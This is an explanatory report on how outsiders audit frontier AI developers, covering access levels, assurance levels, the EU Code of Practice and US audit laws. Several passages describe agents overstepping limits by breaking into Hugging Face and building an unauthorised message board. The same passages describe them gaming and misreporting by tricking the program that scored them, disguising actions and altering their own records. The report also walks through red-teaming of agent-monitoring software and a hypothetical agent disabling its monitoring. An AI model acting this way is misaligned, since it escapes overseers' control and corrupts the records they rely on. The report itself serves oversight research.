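Altman and Brockman also argue that society should decide how far AI may surpass people. The same reasoning applies to acceptable risk. Engineers can estimate whether a model has a 0.1% or a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, but they can't determine from their expertise which figure the public should accept. A government could set that limit, along with rules for handling uncertain results, and leave the choice of tests to developers. One rule might require a company to use the least favourable plausible score unless it can justify another. Under that rule, GPT-5.6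 Sol would have been in the highest of the invented tiers in June 2026, and OpenAI would have had to persuade a regulator that the model belonged in a lower one, using the kind of evidence that convinced METR.

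## What access independent assessors need and how much assurance they can give

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 through an API, the kind of connection paying customers use. OpenAI also provided the model's raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. With this access, METR could catch the model cheating, but it couldn't inspect how OpenAI had trained Sol or check the questionnaire answers.

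Outsiders can help even when a company has capable testers of its own. They bring specialised knowledge and a different perspective, so they can think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR's list of recent work includes two examples. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

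A weak test is still weak when an independent assessor runs it. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. How much an outside assessor can add also depends on what the company lets them see.

### What each kind of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that companies can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. The table applies the paper's levels of model access to the coding agent from the earlier sections.

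| Access to the model | What assessors can do | What they could learn about the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | Whether it misbehaves once customers already have it |
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought or with safeguards switched off | How often it alters its monitoring in trials, and whether refusals hide an ability |
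| Grey-box | See the probabilities behind each output and some internal activations, and fine-tune the model on their own data | How close it came to tampering in runs where it didn't, and whether a little training brings tampering out |
| White-box | See and change all activations, use gradients, and fine-tune with their own training objective | Whether it registers a test as a test internally, and whether changing that signal changes its behaviour |

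Grey-box access can save a great deal of testing. Suppose that at one point in a task the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of issuing a command that switches off its monitoring. Assessors who see only outputs need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen once. Assessors who can see the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) can calculate the chance of a particular command directly:

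*P(command) = p(first token) × p(second, given the first) × p(third, given the first two)*

If these probabilities are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, their product is 1 in 10,000, which the assessors can calculate without waiting for the agent to issue the command. However, they have to guess the command, and the agent might have other ways to switch off its monitoring, so the figure is only a lower bound on the probability that it does so at that point in the task.

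White-box access gives assessors gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output. Assessors can use them to search for an input that triggers tampering, which is quicker than trying inputs one by one. Charnock and colleagues report that this kind of access has uncovered harmful behaviour in open models that ordinary questioning missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model.

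A company can share more or less detail about its training data, the set-up in which customers use the model, its own test results and its safeguards. For test results, the minimum is a statement that nothing the company found contradicts the assessor's findings, as OpenAI once gave METR. A fuller disclosure gives the method and sample sizes, and the fullest includes complete reports and transcripts. Transcripts let assessors count the failures themselves instead of relying on the company's statement.

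Other forms of access are less useful when assessors have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, assessors can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't build new tests or repeat those that went wrong. Extensive documentation would hardly help them in that time, even if they received it on the first day.

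Giving assessors access carries risks for companies. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an assessor who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Hackers also target assessors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving assessors temporary accounts and logging what they do. Other industries already use such measures.

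### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act doesn't require an outside assessor, but companies that sign the Code of Practice accept one. Appendix 3.4 sets conditions for everyone who evaluates a model under the Code, inside or outside the company. Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. For example, evaluators might have a PhD or equivalent experience, have designed a recognised evaluation method, or have worked in a relevant field for three years. The company must give them adequate access to the model, computing power and engineering support, as well as information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past results. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluation with most risks and methods.

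Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, protect the information they receive and keep commercial secrets. A provider is exempt if its model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code gives no guidance on how much to allow.

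After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chains of thought of both. The provider may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data. Without this protection, a company could close the account of anyone who embarrassed it. The provider's disclosure policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

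The Code doesn't settle whether "adequate" access means outputs only or the model's internals as well. Charnock and colleagues offer an interpretation, with three levels of access:

- **AL1:** black-box access and limited information
- **AL2:** fine-tuning, token probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own evaluations
- **AL3:** the model's full internals, internal reports and details of the training data

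They match these levels to three standards in the Code (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods). They consider AL1 the least a signatory can offer, but Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art, which by their own reading points to AL2. AL1 also includes the 20 business days. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so at least some companies were falling short of what the researchers call best practice. They acknowledge that they worked from public information and that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

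The access levels were also written for tests of dangerous capabilities. An assessor who wants to know what an agent tends to do needs records of what it has done, which a company may consider more sensitive than token probabilities.

### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what the assessor receives, while the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much an audience may conclude from the result and what it must still take on trust.

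**Level 1, limited assurance,** covers one system over a few weeks or months. The auditors use an API to test several versions with and without safety filters, and they get an organisation chart, some documents and interviews with key staff. They largely take the company's word about how it trained the system, whether practice matches the documents, and whether other systems exist. For the coding agent, they could conclude that three weeks of tests through the API produced no evidence that it can reliably get past its monitoring, but not that the company has its agents under control. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

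**Level 2, moderate assurance,** takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors get grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They may conclude, for example, that they reproduced the company's tests of the agent and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. An audit at this level might cost $1 million or more.

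A **Level 3 (high assurance)** audit covers the whole company for several years. The auditors have white-box access to every model and continuous access to internal messages about safety, and they can examine any decision. Someone other than the company has to pay them. They could then state, for instance, that the company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size. They have to trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

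**Level 4, very high assurance,** is meant to let auditors confirm that a company complies with agreed restrictions even if it is well funded and does everything it can to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and examine the hardware for tampering, and insiders would receive rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and think it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would still have to trust that nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

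The researchers, writing in January 2026, call level 1 the peak of current practice because only a few recent outside assessments had reached it, including METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. Most outside assessments were one-off tests of models under confidential contracts, and companies could influence their timing, scope and publication. The researchers concede that by the standards of some other fields, work at level 1 wouldn't count as an audit.

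Levels 3 and 4 need tools that aren't ready. To rule out a secret training run, auditors must account for all of a company's computing power and have cryptographic evidence of what each run did. Level 3 also calls for thorough interpretability research on every model. The tests described earlier suggest this is far off, because tools that read activations often failed to find planted behaviours. Level 4 adds hardware that can prove what software it has run. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if large investments began soon, but they marked both dates as uncertain.

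The levels rank audits by how well they protect against a company's mistakes or lies. A model can also falsify evidence, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they altered parts of their own records. An auditor at level 3 who trusts the monitoring tools therefore has to check whether the agents can access them. A higher level also does not prove that a model has no hidden aim. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at level 3.

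The names for types of access can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues include logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) in the black-box access for level 1, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. If a report mentions only "black-box access", readers can't tell whether the assessors had access to logits.

### Why auditors look at the company

An audit can describe a model accurately but still misjudge the risk it poses. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen, all of which could affect an audit of the coding agent.

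The auditors might test the version that customers use while engineers inside the company run a more capable one with wider permissions. The company might change the agent's tools or filters after the audit. Parts that are safe separately might be unsafe together, for example if an agent that can't edit the monitoring can ask another agent to do it. The company might protect the public product well but store the weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

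To catch such errors, auditors need to examine three things together: the models and systems, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance (who decides what and whether people follow the rules). For example, the agent's release checklist may have a signature on every line, but auditors may learn from an interview that the engineer who signed it had only ten minutes to read it.

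The Hugging Face attack supports this argument. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack, so an audit of OpenAI's products would have missed that model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Some assessors had already begun to examine companies' internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, so that it could assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies.

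Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. This is a danger when auditing a whole company, because collecting policies is easier than testing systems. Reading documents can still be worthwhile. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and the wording of the questions. A reviewer can find a bad argument this way without access to the model, but would probably not notice if a good argument relied on false evidence.

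### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of an outside investigation followed the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's findings and methods. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR.

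OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August, for six days on its premises in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000, more than the lowest cost estimate for a complete level 1 audit.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, and set the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the start as 7 July, and almost all the records the investigators read are from that date or later.

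The assessors received more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated even for its own researchers.

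The investigators' findings depended on how much OpenAI shared. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, so they couldn't tell from the sample how many agents had stayed out of the attack. Before the third visit, they pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, from agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was nearly complete, the investigators traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

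OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks they could not solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though all the cases found were small experiments.

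The investigators are frank about the limits of this work:

- **They relied on AI to read the evidence.** Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.
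- **OpenAI controlled publication.** It could remove any non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that they have disclosed any important redaction.
- **They wanted to be invited back.** They were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

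They also took some facts on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, that nothing critical was missing from the ten days after 26 June, and that it hadn't intended the main model for production.

The investigation was narrow by METR's own standards. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The team could do only some of this at OpenAI. Its scope excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

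Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls this "not exactly a complete study". That is true, and the investigators don't claim otherwise. Their report is strong evidence about what one group of agents did over several days in July, because the team had the agents' messages and checked how complete the set was. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, the transcripts and interviews resemble level 2, but the short visits, fixed questions and reliance on OpenAI's statements are closer to level 1.

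### Assessors inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

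Anthropic has also given six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or model architecture details. METR can tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

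Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Accenture was also supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, so its tier is unclear.

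OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | Task | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports, OpenAI may redact confidential information |
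| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities, but only for this run; a broader check of the monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, no publication of results about internal-only models, a longer assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

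Some of these arrangements go well beyond the usual week of API access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Six people from Apollo working for four months is roughly 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators in the summer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes on-site work to examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). This could be valuable because other assessors rely on the same tests.

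The terms still fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

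Under one condition of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee tells Apollo that the company ignored a warning, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

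Zvi welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is a serious legal gap because much of what regulators can enforce against a company under the Code and California's SB 53 is the company's own framework. In early December it was too soon to judge the results, since even the six-week pilot had probably not finished.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

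Embedded assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees the week before. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

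Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his and Korbak's account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

According to Zvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. Balesni recalls that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, since Altman had already promised it. After the November announcement, all three criticised the terms as a retreat from that promise.

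The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an assessor something the assessor needs to know. Whatever the reason the three employees lost their jobs, colleagues who saw it happen may now say less in interviews, and the assessors can't measure how much is left out. Measure 3.5 of the Code bans retaliation against outside evaluators, but it doesn't protect the employees who talk to them.

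### How many assessors there are

CNBC describes the sector as a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety, while more than 20,000 work on artificial general intelligence. Even if the safety figure is right, most of those people are presumably not assessors.

Money may be less scarce than people, at least for METR, the best-known group. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. At $1 million each, that would pay for around 70 level 2 audits, though METR also has research to fund. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but this covers far more than assessment. Other groups may have less money, and there is still disagreement about who should pay them.

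A rough calculation shows how many people the Code might require. Suppose ten companies each release two new models a year, and each model needs a separate outside evaluation for each of the four specified risks. That makes 80 evaluations a year. If each takes three people 20 working days, the total is 4,800 person-days, or about 22 people working full time. Putting a permanent team of six inside each company would take 60 people.

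Neither number is large for an industry of this size, but few people know both frontier models and biology or cybersecurity, and some of them need to work outside the companies being assessed. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep the best teams busy for months at a time, a smaller provider might search in good faith, find nobody qualified, and release its model under the second exemption in Appendix 3.5.

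## Laws on independent audits and on who may carry them out

Illinois will be the first American state to make frontier AI developers hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315, or SB 315) in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the yearly audit goes significantly further than the laws of California and New York. California passed two laws about the auditors themselves in September. In Congress, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would require two different outside checks of the largest companies.

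These laws differ mainly in what the auditor has to find out. An auditor can check *adherence*, meaning whether the developer followed its own safety plan, or *adequacy*, meaning whether the plan is good enough.

Suppose the company with the coding agent promises to run 50 tests before each release, and to hold the agent back if it tampers with its monitoring in any of them. An adherence auditor checks the logs to see whether the company ran all 50 tests and whether any release followed a failure. An adequacy auditor asks whether 50 tests are enough. An agent that tampers in 2% of tests has a 36% chance of passing all 50, so the company could pass an adherence audit every year while relying on tests that can miss such an agent.

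Adherence is easier to judge than adequacy because the auditor compares records with a written promise. But a company that completes 290 of 300 promised runs has broken its promise, while one that completes all 50 it promised has not. Developers who expect an adherence audit therefore have an incentive to promise little, in vague terms. An adequacy audit removes that incentive but requires someone to decide what is adequate.

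| Instrument | Who is covered | What an outsider checks | Who sees the result | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Nothing compulsory | The public sees frameworks, the state gets incident reports | January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Adherence | The state and the public, with redactions | Audits from January 2028 |
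| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state's designation | Risks of a model, if a developer asks | The state gets yearly reports from the organisations | State must act by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells certain AI audits | Compliance with state law | The audited company gets a report | January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Adherence | The government, and the public with redactions | A year after enactment |
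| FRONTIER Act, verification | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Adequacy | The government in full, the public with redactions | A year after the first licence |
| California's proposals | All AI companies | Compliance with state standards | Regulators, without redactions | Not yet law |

### California's law on disclosure

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. A developer that follows a weak framework has still complied. The law doesn't require an outsider to check whether the developer follows its framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but a company could meet that requirement with a few sentences saying that it seldom uses them.

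Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) analysis of the bill. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outside researchers can't compare them with what the companies publish.

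Fourteen months after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide to carrying it out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) describes the law as a way of producing evidence. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait, so the law first requires companies to disclose what they know. It lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims.

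In the first year, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which shows that other governments want to copy this arrangement. The risks have also proved real, as models have found and exploited unknown security holes and got into outside databases without permission. But Ziosi and colleagues still list basic choices for California to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and enough information for the government about serious incidents.

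Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the attack would not qualify on that ground. OpenAI might still have had to report it under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act does not require death or injury, so any loss of control of a frontier model would count.

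### What an Illinois auditor will check

Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the duty to hire an auditor starts a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, requires the auditor to examine compliance with one section. That section covers the framework, the transparency report for each new model, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a ban on materially misleading statements about risk.

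The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. For the coding agent, an auditor might find that the safety manager signed every release but had no power to stop one. This assessment of internal controls is the closest the Illinois audit comes to judging adequacy. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company, but the developer only has to describe its approach to each. An auditor will therefore find it harder to object to a poor approach than to a missing topic.

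The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but assessors of frontier models are still working theirs out, so two Illinois auditors could examine the same company quite differently. The text gives auditors access to all "materials" they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. It doesn't mention staff or models, and the company may forbid auditors to take notes or remove anything from its offices. An auditor who wanted to run the coding agent would have to argue that it counts as material necessary for the audit.

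Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions but must describe and justify them. Officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, though they didn't make clear how.

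Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, so the public report will probably worry companies more than the fine.

### California's rules for auditors

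California doesn't require audits but has rules for those who perform them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The Government Operations Agency must set up the process by 1 January 2028 and must convene working groups on standards and criteria. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature.

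An IVO could judge adequacy, because it works out for itself how to measure a risk, but developers do not have to hire one. An early draft of SB 813 gave them a reason to. If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. It would also have given developers good reason to look for the most lenient IVO, because a lenient certificate would have given the same protection in court as a strict one. Without the presumption, developers may hire an IVO to reassure customers or insurers, or may not hire one at all.

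The companion law sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier version of SB 813 used the same term for an audit that checked compliance with state law or followed an advanced safety standard. Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law's rules, and anyone can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

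Registration identifies auditors to customers and lets the state exclude dishonest ones, but it doesn't establish that an auditor is any good. Illinois requires audits and expects auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but no state body decides in advance who is competent, so the developer decides when it hires one. Illinois audits are due to start a year before California's register opens, although Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up both of California's laws.

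### The federal bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the sponsors tied coverage to AI spending so that the bill would leave start-ups alone. A company must also pass a revenue threshold, so the audits would also not cover a laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing.

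The sponsors' text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates adherence from adequacy more clearly than any of the state laws. It would require a yearly audit of every large developer's compliance with its own framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, but auditors would also get access to staff, records and systems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write frameworks that are easy to comply with. The value of the adherence audit would then depend largely on how demanding those requirements were.

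Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both.

This gives the adequacy audit a criterion, but an odd one. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $300 billion and puts the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion at 2%. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes. If the benefits were only $100 billion, the same model with the same safeguards would fail. The criterion therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and the people who bear the risk need not be the ones who benefit. The verifier would also have to forecast a model's economic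 value, which safety testers are not trained to do. And since tests give little evidence of how likely a model is to have a hidden aim, one honest verifier could easily put the chance of disaster at 0.5% and pass the model, while another put it at 5% and failed it.

The verifier would choose its methods, subject to the state's approval. An applicant for a licence has to submit its benchmarks, metrics and procedures, with a plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Hardly any applicant could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because nobody has tests that can ensure this, so an official would presumably read it more loosely.

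Verification would then run on a schedule:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold it back or edit it first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
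4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the full report and the material behind it. If new information invalidated a finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Others besides the developer would therefore judge whether its justification still held, whereas the EU Code largely leaves that judgment to the developer.

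These duties might start late. A very large developer would have to retain a verifier within a year after the first organisation with capacity to take on the work is licensed. If no such organisation were licensed, the duty would never start.

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The main duties in SB 53 and the Illinois law fall within these areas. A company could argue that states may no longer enforce them, and a state could reply that obligations that predate the bill are not "new". But the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that it would block existing ones too. California's register might survive, since its duties apply to auditors, not developers.

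### The White House accord and California's reply

The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in late September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Auditors of internal controls usually check whether a company follows them. The accord has no legal force, so a signatory could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, and regulators gain no right to the auditor's findings. The accord may still matter if a company that has publicly promised an audit would be embarrassed to go without one.

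Seven weeks later, California published recommendations that went much further. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom accuses the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". His officials propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that independent organisations test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. Under their proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors.

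Under the recommendations, licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. For the coding agent, the state might require that it be unable to disable its monitoring unnoticed. A licensed organisation would decide which tasks to set, how many runs to do and how to count ambiguous cases. The state would thus decide what risk is acceptable and leave the technical choices to specialists, but if the standard contains no number, the organisation that chooses between 300 and 30,000 runs also decides how much risk is acceptable.

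Giving the state unredacted findings would close the gap in the Illinois text. But the state would then hold a collection of secrets worth stealing, and would need much better security than a state agency usually has.

None of this is law until the Legislature passes it, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, California could probably no longer require the outside tests. The state's safety standards and shutdown power are not clearly in any of the bill's three areas, so they might survive, but California would lose its main way of checking whether companies met the standards.

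### The case for private verifiers and the case against

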